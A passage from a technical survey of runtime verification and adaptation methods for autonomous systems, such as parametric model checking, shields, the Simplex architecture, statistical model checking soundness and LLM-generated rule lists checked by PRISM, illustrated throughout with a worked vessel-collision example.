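The size of the formula matters even more during operation. In the second row of the table, the fragment method's formulas contain 2,629 arithmetic operations and Storm's contains 593,426. Evaluating Storm's formula for the same variant's expected running time took more than two hours, while evaluating the fragment method's formulas took 16 milliseconds. A manager could not use Storm's formula, even though Storm had derived it successfully.

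Decisions make exact formulas even harder to compute, because the best policy can change with the parameters. If the vessel can hold its course or slow down, its lowest failure probability is the smaller of the values given by two formulas. A model with twenty states and two actions in each has more than a million policies. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, replace the exact result with a simple polynomial. They sample parameter values, compute the best result for each sample, and fit the polynomial to these results with a stated error margin.

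Such an approximation can be very close. For the vessel, the straight line 0.0006 + 0.465·p stays within 0.0007 of p/(2 + p) for every p up to 0.15. In general, though, Chi and colleagues' guarantee allows larger errors for a small share of the parameter values, measured by the distribution the engineers sampled from. The values in an unanticipated situation may well fall into that share, because the engineers thought them unlikely.

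### Reusing the previous check

Incremental verification keeps the results that a change to the model cannot affect. The chance of failure from a state depends only on the states that the system can reach from it. On a three-leg voyage, a change in the first leg leaves the results for the other two valid, while a change in the last leg affects all three. The clear-water and near-traffic states can each lead to the other, so the manager must recompute the results for both when p changes.

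*Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues) extends this idea to some structural changes in MDPs. The paper's models contain constants that determine which states exist, such as the number of queries a network device sends before it claims an address. When a constant changes, the paper's tool identifies the states where different rules now apply and rebuilds the model from there. It then searches for the best policy, starting from the previous best one. Each time below is the total for a series of models in which one constant varies.

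| Benchmark, largest model | Building: from scratch / incremental | Solving: from scratch / incremental |
|---|---|---|
| mer, 592,000 states | 430 s / 44 s | 71 s / 66 s |
| firewire, 398,000 states | 62 s / 10 s | 39 s / 38 s |
| zeroconf, 5.8 million states | 854 s / 314 s | 9,334 s / 4,218 s |

For the mer models, building was about ten times as fast. Solving was at best about twice as fast, and in one series it was slightly slower. On the largest zeroconf models, though, faster solving saved more time than faster building, because those models take so long to solve. The engineers also need to have written the rules that generate the new states. A model that counts nearby ships can gain states when its limit rises from three to five, but changing a constant in the vessel's model can't add a drifting state.

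Gerasimou, Calinescu and Banks, in *Efficient Runtime Quantitative Verification Using Caching, Lookahead and Nearly-Optimal Reconfiguration*, reuse whole results instead. Their manager stores recent results, computes responses to possible changes in advance, and accepts a nearly optimal configuration to avoid analysing every one.

The vessel's manager could round p up to the next multiple of 0.005 and look up the stored failure probability. Rounding up is safe because a higher p always means a higher failure probability. In clear water, the manager could use spare time to compute results for p = 0.055 and 0.06. Caching works well when the same conditions recur and few numbers vary. Three numbers with 20 possible values each have 8,000 combinations, but ten have about 10 trillion. Adding a state that the system can reach makes the stored results obsolete.

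### Models that depend on each other

Engineers can also describe a system with several small models instead of one large one. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) presents ULTIMATE, a framework that verifies such models together. In one example, a robot helps people dress. ULTIMATE first uses one model to compute the robot's chance of picking up the garment within 90 seconds, because that probability is an input to another model.

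Some dependencies are circular. For example, a controller configures the robot's user monitor according to the monitor's accuracy, which itself depends on the configuration. ULTIMATE turns such a loop into equations.

The same thing could happen on the vessel. Suppose p is 0.07 at normal speed and 0.04 at low speed, and the operator has its vessels slow down in a share of encounters equal to ten times their failure probability x. Then

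```
x = p / (2 + p)
p = 0.07 − 0.3·x
```

The only solution with x between 0 and 1 is x = 0.0296, with p = 0.061, which just meets the bound. Checking either model alone with a guessed input could give the wrong verdict.

If ULTIMATE can derive formulas for every model in the loop, it solves the equations directly. Otherwise it runs a model checker repeatedly and searches for inputs that minimise the mismatch, which can leave a small error. Calinescu and colleagues prove that their algorithm returns the correct value, but they assume that the solver finds the relevant solution. If a loop has two solutions between 0 and 1, the equations alone don't determine which one describes the system.

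Verifying each of seven sample properties from five case studies took between 0.03 and 3.1 seconds on a laptop. That is fast enough for a vessel with minutes to spare, though the models were fairly small.

### Known conditions in any order

Another option is to prove in advance a bound that holds no matter how the conditions alternate. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) do this for an aircraft that follows a taxiway by camera. Its neural network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones, so they built a separate Markov chain for each lighting condition. A scenario is one condition that lasts a fixed time, here 20 steps.

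For each scenario and every starting state, the method computes the chance that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline, and where it ends up if it doesn't. This took about 80 seconds for both scenarios. Matrix multiplication then gives the results for any sequence of scenarios. PRISM took 7 seconds for two bright scenarios in a row and 482 seconds for 64.

If the order is unknown, the proof needs a condition φ on the probabilities of the aircraft's positions. Whenever a scenario starts with φ true, its error probability must be at most ε, and φ must be true again at the end if no error has occurred. If every scenario passes this test, then for k scenarios in any order

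```
error probability ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ
```

For the vessel, each voyage can serve as a scenario, with "starts in clear water" as φ. A normal voyage fails with probability 0.024 and a holiday voyage with probability 0.036, so ε is 0.036. The chance of at least one failure in five voyages is then at most 17%, whatever the mix of normal and holiday voyages. For five normal voyages the chance is only 12%, but the bound stays at 17% because the rule applies the worst rate to every voyage.

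For the aircraft, the bound on the error grows quickly over successive scenarios. Watson and colleagues found an ε of 0.01 for bright scenarios alone, which limits the error over five scenarios to 4.9%. For any mix of bright and dark scenarios, they used an ε of 0.306, which gives a limit of 84% over five scenarios, a valid bound but too high to be reassuring. They caution that their models are highly abstract and that the error probabilities are only a rough indication.

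The rule covers known conditions that occur in an unexpected order or number. It doesn't cover fog if the engineers have no fog images, or a change of light halfway through a 20-step scenario. It also treats the estimated probabilities as exact, although they come from finite data. Each combination of condition and state needs its own set of images, so 15 aircraft states and two lighting conditions require 30 sets.

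Adding fog later would require 15 more sets and one more summary, and the summaries for bright and dark would remain valid. But if fog violated φ, the engineers would have to find a new φ and check all three conditions against it, probably with a higher ε.

### Simulated runs instead of exact computation

Statistical model checking simulates many runs of the model and counts the failures. It can generate states on demand, so its memory use doesn't grow with the size of the model. Structural changes are also easy to handle, because the manager adds the new state to the simulator and doesn't have to rederive a formula. But the method needs a fixed policy, because a simulator can't try every possible choice at once.

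Simulation can verify a model only to a chosen confidence level. If 2.4% of about 2,600 simulated voyages fail, the Clopper–Pearson interval shows with 95% confidence that the vessel model's failure probability is below 0.03. Reaching the same conclusion with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 48,000 voyages. If the model's true failure probability were 0.0299, even the Clopper–Pearson interval would require about 8 million. A manager with a deadline must therefore allow for the result "unknown" and treat it as a failed check.

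This confidence applies only to the model. The simulated voyages use p = 0.05 from the table, so even a million of them provide no evidence that p is really 0.05.

### Tools that promise more than they deliver

A statistical method is sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level requires. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the default methods of existing tools and found many unsound. Five of eight tools estimate probabilities soundly when the user fixes the number of runs, but only two of ten do when the user fixes the desired precision.

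Several unsound methods approximate the data with a normal distribution, which works poorly for some probabilities. Others check the interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough, so they tend to stop when chance has made it look precise. Confidence sequences avoid the problem of repeated checks.

Sound methods can also be fast. Estimating a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs with the widely used Okamoto bound, a special case of Hoeffding's inequality. It takes at most 9,701 with the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Budde and colleagues recommend.

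Their list of unsound methods includes the Wilson score interval, which Schnitzer and colleagues used to certify policies. The estimate that the vessel needs about 1,700 real encounters to certify its bound when only p is uncertain also relied on that interval. The sound Clopper–Pearson interval requires about the same number in this case.

Exact model checkers have had soundness problems too. Budde and colleagues note that value iteration can give arbitrarily wrong results under a common rule that stops the computation when the values barely change between sweeps. On the long ocean passage with arrival and traffic probabilities of 0.002, a checker that stops when no value changes by more than 0.0001 could report a failure probability of about 0.0002, when the correct value is 0.048. Researchers have since developed sound stopping rules for many kinds of model.

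Averages are harder than probabilities to estimate by simulation, because a rare run can dominate them. Budde and colleagues tested a standard 95% interval on a model in which one run in a thousand yields a very large reward. With 500 runs, the interval contained the true average only 39% of the time, because about 61% of such samples include no large reward.

If a run has no length limit, the practical method gives only a lower bound on the average, which can't prove that a vehicle uses at most 400 joules on average. If the number of steps is limited and the maximum energy use per step is known, the method can also give a sound upper bound. Engineers who want to verify an energy budget by simulation should therefore write a time limit into the requirement.

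## Changing the controller so that the requirements hold again

When the updated model fails its check, the manager must change the system's behaviour or its requirements. Suppose the records have raised the estimate of p, the vessel's risk in each encounter with traffic, from 0.05 to 0.07. The failure probability of a voyage is then 0.034, over the limit of 0.03. The manager can stop the vessel in the most dangerous situations, switch to a simpler controller, forbid particular manoeuvres, or relax a less important requirement. Any of these can make the proof succeed again, but the new proof usually depends on something the old one didn't need, such as how safe a stopped vessel is.

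### Blocking the most critical situations

Vázquez and colleagues call their method SAVE (Situation-Aware Verification and control synthEsis). Before deployment, SAVE takes the grid of situations from the operational design domain (ODD), with one Markov chain per starting situation, and gives each chain a criticality score equal to the amount by which it misses its requirement, or 0 if it meets it. For example, if success must have a probability of at least 0.96, a situation with a success probability of 0.85 scores 0.11. The engineers revise the controllers until they find no more violations.

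In operation, SAVE repeats these steps:

1. It records the ship's current situation and any failure.
2. It updates the transition probabilities and rebuilds the chains.
3. It has PRISM score the chain that starts in the current situation. If there is no violation, the ship carries on.
4. If there is one, SAVE scores all the situations and picks the worst. It deletes every transition out of that situation and adds a self-loop with probability 1.
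5. It scores the remaining situations again, because blocking one changes the results for the others. It stops when no violation remains or when it has blocked a preset maximum number of situations.

The ship can still enter a blocked situation, but in the model nothing can happen to it afterwards. In the maritime case, blocking represents a crash stop, an emergency manoeuvre that halts the ship as fast as possible. If the engineers have prepared several controllers, SAVE gives priority to one that violates no requirement and is least likely to take the ship outside its ODD.

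The researchers tested SAVE on 20 disturbed variants of a simplified ship model. Over the next 50 situations, the probability of having too little time to avoid a collision had to stay below 0.99, and the probability of a near collision below 0.95. Without adaptation, every variant violated at least one of these requirements. SAVE could block up to four situations and removed the violations in 14 of the 20 variants. Blocking one situation was enough in some variants, while at least one needed all four. Each of the six failures involved the near-collision requirement, with a score above 0.04.

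A near-collision score of 0.04999 means that a near collision was practically certain, because a probability can't exceed 1 and so the score can't exceed 0.05. SAVE repaired one variant with this score by blocking two situations, but failed on two others with the same score. The score therefore ranks the situations but doesn't show whether a repair is possible. The other requirement can't score above 0.01, so when a ship violates both, SAVE will usually choose which situation to block first based on the near-collision score. Vázquez and colleagues mention normalising the scores but leave it out of the paper.

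The loose bounds also make success fairly easy. Even if failure was certain before, the requirement holds again once slightly more than 5% of runs end in a blocked situation instead of a near collision. A ship with a 5.8% chance of a near collision in every situation would also meet it. The 14 successes are evidence that the loop works, but the repaired ships may still have been unsafe.

The paper's subject is unforeseen situations in general, but the disturbances altered only the transition probabilities. No variant contained a new situation, such as a third type of vessel. The crash stop exists only as a self-loop in the model, and the researchers list implementing it as future work.

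### What blocking costs the vessel

With p at 0.07 and the same bound of 0.03 for every starting state, clear water (C) scores 0.004 and near traffic (N) scores 0.071, so SAVE would block N. Blocking N reduces the failure probability to zero in the model, but only 66.7% of voyages arrive, compared with 97.6% under the original table, because a third stop at their first encounter. The real vessel meets the bound only if s, the probability that another ship hits it while it is stopped, is at most 0.09. The vessel has never stopped near traffic, so its records can't be used to estimate s.

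In practice, the vessel could sail on once the traffic had passed. Stopping would then be a manoeuvre with risk s per encounter, and s would have to be below about 0.062, as for any other manoeuvre.

With a finer grid, blocking restricts the vessel much less. Suppose the time to collision is short in one encounter out of ten, with a risk of 0.34, and long in the others, with a risk of 0.04. The average risk is still 0.07, but the vessel can now limit its stops, which are harmless in the table, to the encounters where the time is short.

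| Response near traffic | Safe distance lost | Arrives | Stops on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course, p = 0.07 | 3.4% | 96.6% | 0% |
| Stop at every encounter | 0% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Stop only if the time to collision is short | 1.7% | 93.6% | 4.7% |
| Slow down at every encounter, p = 0.04 | 2.0% | 98.0% | 0% |

The third response meets the bound even if other ships hit up to 28% of the stopped vessels. But SAVE wouldn't settle on it if the bound of 0.03 also applied to voyages that start near traffic. From an encounter with a long time to collision, the failure probability is still 0.056, so SAVE would block those encounters too. The engineers would have to set a separate bound for encounters. A bound of 0.09 would work, because the failure probability near traffic is 0.09 when it is exactly 0.03 in clear water.

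Slowing down leads to more arrivals than stopping and still meets the bound, as long as the estimated risk of 0.04 is right. The blocking loop can't produce such a manoeuvre, because it only removes possibilities. There is little evidence for the 0.04 estimate, because the vessel has slowed down much less often than it has held its course. Its interval model gave a risk between 0.02 and 0.08. At 0.08, slowing down would violate the requirement by more than holding course does.

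### A simple controller in reserve

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs an unverifiable advanced controller that normally steers the system with a simpler baseline controller that has a safety proof. A decision module chooses between them. It must switch to the baseline controller before the system leaves the set of recoverable states, from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. To switch in time, the module adds a margin for how far the state can change between two checks.

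Suppose the vessel travels at 6 m/s and its baseline controller can brake at 0.05 m/s². The vessel needs 6²/(2 · 0.05) = 360 metres to stop. If the decision module checks every five seconds, the vessel covers another 30 metres between checks, so the module should switch when an obstacle ahead is within 390 metres.

The baseline controller can be very simple. In an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, it performs a fixed roll and pull-up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the baseline controller doesn't have to do the advanced controller's job, which makes Simplex attractive for controllers built on machine learning. If a neural network steers badly because it wasn't trained on fog, the proof still holds, since it doesn't depend on how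 the network behaves.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the system is safe only if the baseline controller and the decision module execute correctly, and that the original design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. A changed environment is also a problem, because the recoverable states come from a model of how the system moves. If a heavy load reduces the vessel's braking to 0.04 m/s², it needs 450 metres to stop. The module still switches at 390 metres, which is too late even though both controllers work as specified. The Ingenuity helicopter had a similar weakness, because its only fallback was a landing that needed the velocity estimates it had just lost.

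Some newer versions do part of the proof during operation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace the advance proof of the baseline controller, so both controllers can be neural networks. In simulations of groups of F-16 aircraft, this method provably prevented collisions even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands. Other designs compute in real time which positions the system could reach to decide when to switch controllers. Such a design could use the vessel's latest measured braking rate and move the switching distance to 480 metres. But someone has to notice and measure the weaker braking before the vessel needs to brake.

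### Shields that forbid unsafe actions

A shield intervenes less than Simplex does. It leaves the controller in charge and removes only the actions that are too dangerous in the current state. Researchers developed shields mainly for reinforcement learning, where a system would otherwise try harmful actions to learn from them.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a shield that allows action a in a state if

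```
P(no failure within h steps, taking a now and the safest actions afterwards) ≥ 1 − θ
```

The engineers choose the horizon h and the permitted risk θ. If no action qualifies, the shield allows the safest one and any that are nearly as safe. The system can therefore always act, but in these states it exceeds the permitted risk.

The shield starts with unknown transition probabilities. It estimates them while the system learns, and PRISM recomputes the shield from the new estimates. Suppose an action leads to failure with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the 10% and allows it. The trade-off between safety and information is the same as for robust and optimistic policies.

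The shield is "adaptive" because its knowledge improves. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment itself stays the same and that every possible transition is known, so the method does not cover a sudden rise in p or a missing state.

This kind of shield also does not account for the risks a system has already taken. On the ordinary voyage, a limit of 0.062 per encounter keeps the failure probability at 0.03. On the long ocean passage, where the vessel has a 0.002 probability of arriving at each step and the same probability of meeting traffic, that limit allows a failure probability of 0.058.

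### A budget for risk

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield with a budget, which is the probability of failure still allowed. At each step, the shield assigns a new budget to each possible next state. It allows an action only if the average of these new budgets, weighted by the worst-case transition probabilities, is no more than the current budget.

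The vessel starts in clear water with a budget of 0.03. Arrival needs no budget, so the shield can set aside 0.09 for an encounter:

```
0.7 · 0.03 + 0.1 · 0.09 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.03
```

Holding course near traffic carries a risk of 0.07 and leaves an allowed risk of (0.09 − 0.07)/0.93 = 0.0215 for the rest of the voyage. If the vessel always slowed down from then on, its risk would be only 0.0196, so the shield can let it hold its course this time. In the next encounter the allowed risk is only 0.0645, less than 0.07, so the vessel must slow down. A limit without memory would have to allow the 0.07 risk in every encounter or in none.

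Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield allows exactly the safe policies of a model with uncertain probabilities. They learn this model from sampled transitions with a PAC guarantee, so the real system is safe with the same confidence. In their experiments, the shields maintained safety in unknown environments, and performance improved with more samples. Shields based on single estimates of the probabilities sometimes violated the requirement.

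The confidence applies to the environment that produced the samples. If p rises after the engineers have learned the model, the true probabilities may lie outside the model's ranges, and the shield will then keep allocating a budget that the vessel has already exceeded.

### Shields for dynamics that change

Some shields adapt when the way the system moves changes. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand et al., 2025) presents one for robots whose mass or friction can differ between runs and isn't measured by any sensor. The shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions that a neural network learned in advance. It fits the weights to the latest observed movements, which takes little computation and no retraining. For each candidate action, it predicts how far the robot will be from danger and subtracts a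 margin based on the size of recent prediction errors. It rejects the action if the result isn't positive.

Simulated robots were trained with gravity, mass, friction and other parameters between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and with more obstacles. The shield, combined with a training method that discourages risky behaviour, kept constraint violations low with little loss of performance. Several other methods either violated the constraints more often or performed poorly. The shield made runs take between 5% and 45% longer to compute.

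Their theorem is much weaker than these results:

```
average rate of violations ≤ δ + ε · (1 − δ)
```

Here δ, set to 2% in the experiments, is the share of predictions whose error exceeds the margin. The second term allows for steps where the shield finds no safe action, and the theorem gives no tighter range for ε than 0 to 1. With ε = 0.1, the bound is already 12%. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing ε = 0 would require complete knowledge of the dynamics. They also name "false confidence" as the main risk, for example when the training data barely cover extreme conditions, and recommend using the shield as one of several layers of protection.

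*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) obtains a stronger guarantee by proving safety in advance for all values of the unknown quantities. In one example, a train must stop before a given point, but its brakes don't respond exactly as commanded. Its actual acceleration is θ·u + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield relies only on guaranteed braking, calculated from the lowest possible θ and the highest possible φ.

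Suppose the train travels at 30 m/s and can command braking of 1 m/s². If θ is at least 0.6 and φ at most 0.1, it will decelerate by at least 0.5 m/s² and has to start braking 900 metres before the stopping point. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.85 and φ at most 0.05, it will decelerate by at least 0.8 m/s², and about 560 metres are enough. The train only has to update the bounds, because the proof already covers every value.

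In this design, new knowledge can only make the shield more permissive. That is appropriate for an unknown constant, but not for brakes that get worse. If the rails become wet after the measurements, the train will still rely on 0.8 m/s². In a second example, an unknown slope can vary along the track, but no faster than a stated rate. Engineers could perhaps treat wear the same way, but they would have to state in advance how fast it can progress.

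Requirements can also change during operation. When a robot explores unknown territory, each new obstacle adds a place it must avoid. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) prepares for a set of possible requirements at design time, so that a fast procedure can adjust the shield when the robot finds an obstacle. Computing a new shield from scratch could cause a fatal delay. On the vessel, adjusting the shield this way would help with a half-submerged container once the sensors had detected it.

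### Acting safely under several models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with a set of models instead of one. Each model comes with a controller and a proof that the controller is safe if the model is right. The system takes only actions that are safe under every model still in the set. After each action, it discards the models that contradict what happened, which usually leaves it more actions to choose from.

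The vessel could use this method when it meets an unfamiliar craft that may be drifting, sailing straight ahead or turning in a circle. At first it has to keep clear of all three paths. Once the radar shows the craft moving steadily in a straight line, the vessel can discard the drifting and turning models and pass closer. Fulton and Platzer also describe a version that gives priority to safe actions likely to rule out a model, so the system identifies the correct one sooner.

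Many of the models come from systematically modifying an existing model together with its proof. One modification adds an unknown disturbance and adjusts the controller to allow for it. Another turns a stationary obstacle into a moving one. Generating models this way makes it practical to prepare for deviations that engineers consider possible but can't measure beforehand.

In a simulated cruise control system, an unknown factor changed how strongly the car responded to commands. There were no crashes in 1,000 training runs with the method, compared with 204 with an earlier method by some of the same researchers. The new method also earned more reward.

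The safety theorem requires the true model to be in the set from the beginning. If it isn't, observations may eventually contradict every model and leave the set empty. Every action is then trivially "safe under all remaining models", so the published procedure would allow the vessel to do anything. An engineer can easily prevent this by starting the fallback when the set is empty, and could also use the empty set as an alarm, since it shows that none of the models was right. But a wrong model can survive for a long time because it happens to match everything seen so far, and the set is not empty while it does.

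A larger set of models is more likely to contain the true one, but it leaves fewer actions that are safe under every model, possibly none. The method also works better for models of physical laws than for models of probabilities. One observation can show that a craft isn't drifting, but a single loss of safe distance doesn't rule out p = 0.05. For the vessel's table, the manager would have to use a statistical test to discard models, and would sometimes discard the right one.

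### Relaxing a requirement on purpose

Sometimes no controller can meet all the requirements, so one of them must be relaxed. With p at 0.07, slowing down near traffic restores the safety bound. But if slowing down adds one step to each encounter, the average voyage takes 5.9 steps. To keep the safety requirement, an operator who had required at most 5.5 steps could accept 5.9 until the traffic thins out.

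*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu, Koe et al., 2024) automates the weakening of requirements. Engineers specify an ideal requirement and the weakest version they would accept. When something goes wrong, an optimiser looks for the smallest weakening within that range that the system can achieve, and the actions that achieve it. When conditions improve, it tightens the requirement again as far as possible.

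The example is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. If it loses sight of the pipe, it should regain contact within 5 seconds, or at worst within 15. Its thrust should exceed 100 newtons, or at worst 50. In 100 random scenarios with murky water and failing thrusters, the vehicle inspected 86 metres of pipeline on average, compared with 50 metres under an existing method with fixed responses. The optimiser's results also varied more, with a standard deviation of 37 metres compared with 23. The optimiser added 0.35 seconds to each control cycle, within the 0.5 seconds available, and failed to find a solution in less than 2% of adaptation cycles.

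Chu and colleagues write that the method is unsuitable for hard safety requirements such as collision avoidance, because those should not be negotiable. It also can't handle probabilistic requirements, and it predicts the vehicle's movements with a deterministic model. Its main use for the vessel would be to relax requirements on time or comfort while another method enforces the 0.03 requirement.

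*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) weakens a different kind of requirement, under which the system must behave in certain ways as long as the environment satisfies stated assumptions. When a recorded event breaks an assumption, the paper's algorithm finds a weaker specification by removing as few formulas as possible. For now, engineers can use the algorithm only in advance, by guessing which assumptions might fail and preparing a weaker specification for each, so it doesn't help with failures they didn't anticipate.

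### Rule lists from a language model

Most of these methods repair or restrict a controller for one environment. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) looks for controllers that a system can reuse in new environments. A language model writes the controller as an ordered list of rules, and PRISM checks the list against a model of each new environment before the system uses it. The guarantee comes entirely from PRISM's check, so it doesn't depend on the language model being right.

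The main test uses grid worlds, which stand in for buildings with different floor plans. A robot has to visit three goals in order while avoiding static obstacles and one that moves. The robot moves as intended 70% of the time and otherwise slips to either side with equal probability. A typical rule allows any move that brings the robot closer to its next goal, doesn't hit a wall and can't slip into the moving obstacle's path. Because the rules refer to such features and not to particular squares, they can still apply to a map the language model has never seen.

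The language model gets detailed feedback from PRISM while it writes a list. In one case, the robot's probability of avoiding the moving obstacle on the way to the first goal was 0.187, below the required 0.7. The feedback showed which rule had allowed a move that could make the robot slip into the obstacle, and the language model added a condition to that rule. A search over small edits then improves the best lists.

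This table gives the share of unseen grid worlds on which each kind of controller passed the check. The patterned grids have the same general layout, such as rooms joined by doors.

| Controller | Random grids | Patterned grids |
|---|---|---|
| Rule lists by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91% | 89% |
| Rule lists by GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 68% |
| Rule lists by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning, same features | 77% | 60% |
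| Decision trees, same features | 58% | 60% |
| Decision trees, raw coordinates | 1% | 0% |

The last two rows show how much the results depend on the features, which the researchers wrote by hand for each domain. Feedback and editing also matter. The first list Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote passed on 76% of the random grids and 43% of the patterned ones.

Before each run, the manager checks its current rule list on the new map and keeps it if it passes. Otherwise, it checks the other lists in its library, and if none of them passes, it has the language model write a new one. Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, while having PRISM compute a policy for that map alone took 15 to 103 times as long. Writing a new list took about 13 minutes, longer than computing a policy directly, so it saves time only if the system reuses the list. On patterned grids of 14 by 14 squares, three uses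 were enough to save time overall.

If the new list also fails, the manager postpones the run and records the failure. It can optionally have PRISM compute a policy for the new environment, but not for the grid worlds, because PRISM can't export a policy that has to satisfy several requirements jointly. In three test sequences with 36 runs in total, stored lists covered about 85% of the runs and new lists covered most of the rest, so the manager postponed only one or two. Postponing is acceptable for a vessel in port, but a vessel that meets the new conditions at sea needs another fallback.

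The method did badly where there was little room for error. In a version of Pac-Man, the probability that the ghosts catch the player had to be at most 0.56. For games of 50 moves, even perfect play comes within 0.009 of that limit. No rule list or other controller met this requirement at 50 or 100 moves. The grid worlds leave more room for error, since the robot may hit the moving obstacle in up to 30% of runs on the way to each goal.

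Arya and colleagues assume that the model of each new environment is exact. A building's floor plan may be nearly exact, but the probability of a slip depends on the floor and the robot's wheels. For the vessel, PRISM would accept the rule "slow down near traffic" because the model gives that manoeuvre a risk of 0.04 and the voyage a failure probability of 0.020. If slowing down doesn't help in the new traffic and the real risk is 0.07, the vessel violates its requirement even though the rule passes the check. The researchers plan to check stored rule lists against models updated from operating data, as SAVE does. The vessel would then have to slow down in many real encounters before its manager could correct the 0.04 estimate.

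## What a guarantee still says after the model has changed

Suppose p has risen to 0.07, and the vessel's manager responds by slowing down near traffic. PRISM finds a failure probability of 0.020 in the updated model, so the model meets the bound of 0.03 again. To conclude that the vessel will meet it too, the engineers need six premises:

1. The model represents every situation that matters.
2. It includes every transition that can happen.
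3. Its numbers come from data about the present environment.
4. The stated confidence holds over all the manager's checks together.
5. The vessel recognises the situation it is in.
6. The verified controller is the one that runs, and the switch to it is safe and in time.

The proof doesn't cover a vessel for which any of these premises is false. To keep the overall bound at 0.03, the probability that at least one premise is false can be no more than about 1.1%. If that is divided equally among the premises, the engineers need to be 99.8% sure of each one.

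### Situations and transitions the model leaves out

A model can omit a situation without anyone noticing. The best protection so far is the catch-all state F, which counts everything unlisted as a failure, together with a statistical limit on how often the vessel enters it. But F covers only situations that the log records as unlisted. If the camera system classifies a boat towing a wide net as an ordinary fishing boat, the log shows a normal encounter and the event isn't counted in F.

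Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019), in *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, grade uncertainty from complete knowledge, through known and then unknown gaps, to total ignorance. They require a self-adaptive system to keep observing the sources of uncertainty that affect it. A system can do this for sensor noise, which is on their list of sources, but not for fishing nets if nobody has yet identified them as a source.

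A similar objection applies to the list of transitions, since no log can show that a transition has probability zero. The vessel's engineers can reply that unlisted events only have to be rare enough, and a fleet of 50 can test this in about ten days. They still have to assume that the next voyages will resemble the logged ones.

### Data from before a change

Change detection and observation ageing address that assumption, but both take time. When p jumps from 0.05 to 0.15, the cumulative-sum test takes about 215 voyages to raise the alarm, and each of those voyages fails with probability 0.070. The vessel violates its bound during this period, whatever the manager's model indicates.

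The engineers could make a weaker claim, that the risk stays below 0.03 on average over the long run. This holds if the manager brings the risk back to 0.024 after every alarm and such jumps are at least 1,700 voyages apart. That spacing is a new assumption about the environment, and the log can support it only if the log covers many jumps.

Weyns and colleagues require the assurance argument to be up to date before the system starts any operation that the old argument didn't cover. A vessel that plans to enter unfamiliar waters can comply by waiting in port, but it can't do so when the traffic around it changes, because it is already in the new conditions when it detects them.

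Adaptation itself also makes data obsolete. The proof of 0.020, for example, rests on the thinly supported estimate of 0.04 for slowing down.

### Confidence over repeated checks

Each time the manager computes a 95% range for p, it accepts a 5% risk that the range misses the true value. Over a hundred checks on independent data, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the checks, so that each has an error rate of 0.05%. This makes Hoeffding's ranges wider by a factor of

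```
√( ln(2/0.0005) / ln(2/0.05) )  ≈  1.5
```

To get back to the old width, the manager needs 2.25 times as many observations.

In practice, the manager keeps checking one growing log, so its errors overlap and 99.4% is too high, but the problem remains. An observed frequency keeps straying from the true probability. By the law of the iterated logarithm, these deviations shrink slightly more slowly than 1/√n, while the usual ranges shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, for small enough error rates, an endless series of such ranges can be certain to exclude the true value at some point. This applies even to Clopper–Pearson ranges, which are sound for a single check.

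The result exposes a flaw in earlier correctness proofs. Learning an MDP with a PAC guarantee usually means sampling the system, computing ranges, solving the interval model, and repeating until the answer is precise enough. Most published methods allow the full error rate in every round. Their proofs rely on the assumption that only the last round matters, because the user never sees the others. However, which round is last depends on the data, and the procedure may stop precisely because the ranges look good by chance.

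Kueffner and colleagues list six works with this flaw, including the paper by Suilen and colleagues on robust anytime learning. The six works lack a valid proof, but Kueffner and colleagues found no implementation with Hoeffding's ranges that fails reliably, probably because those ranges are so wide.

Ashok and colleagues had avoided the flaw in theory by giving each round a smaller share of the error rate, but Kueffner and colleagues found a bug in the code that divided it. The shares also shrank too quickly. If the vessel's manager checks after every 100 visits to N and halves the share each time, Hoeffding's range never gets narrower than ±0.059, however long the log grows. The vessel's margin is only 0.012.

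A confidence sequence solves the problem by making a single promise about all the ranges:

```
ordinary ranges:       for every n,  P( range n contains p ) ≥ 0.95
confidence sequence:   P( for every n, range n contains p ) ≥ 0.95
```

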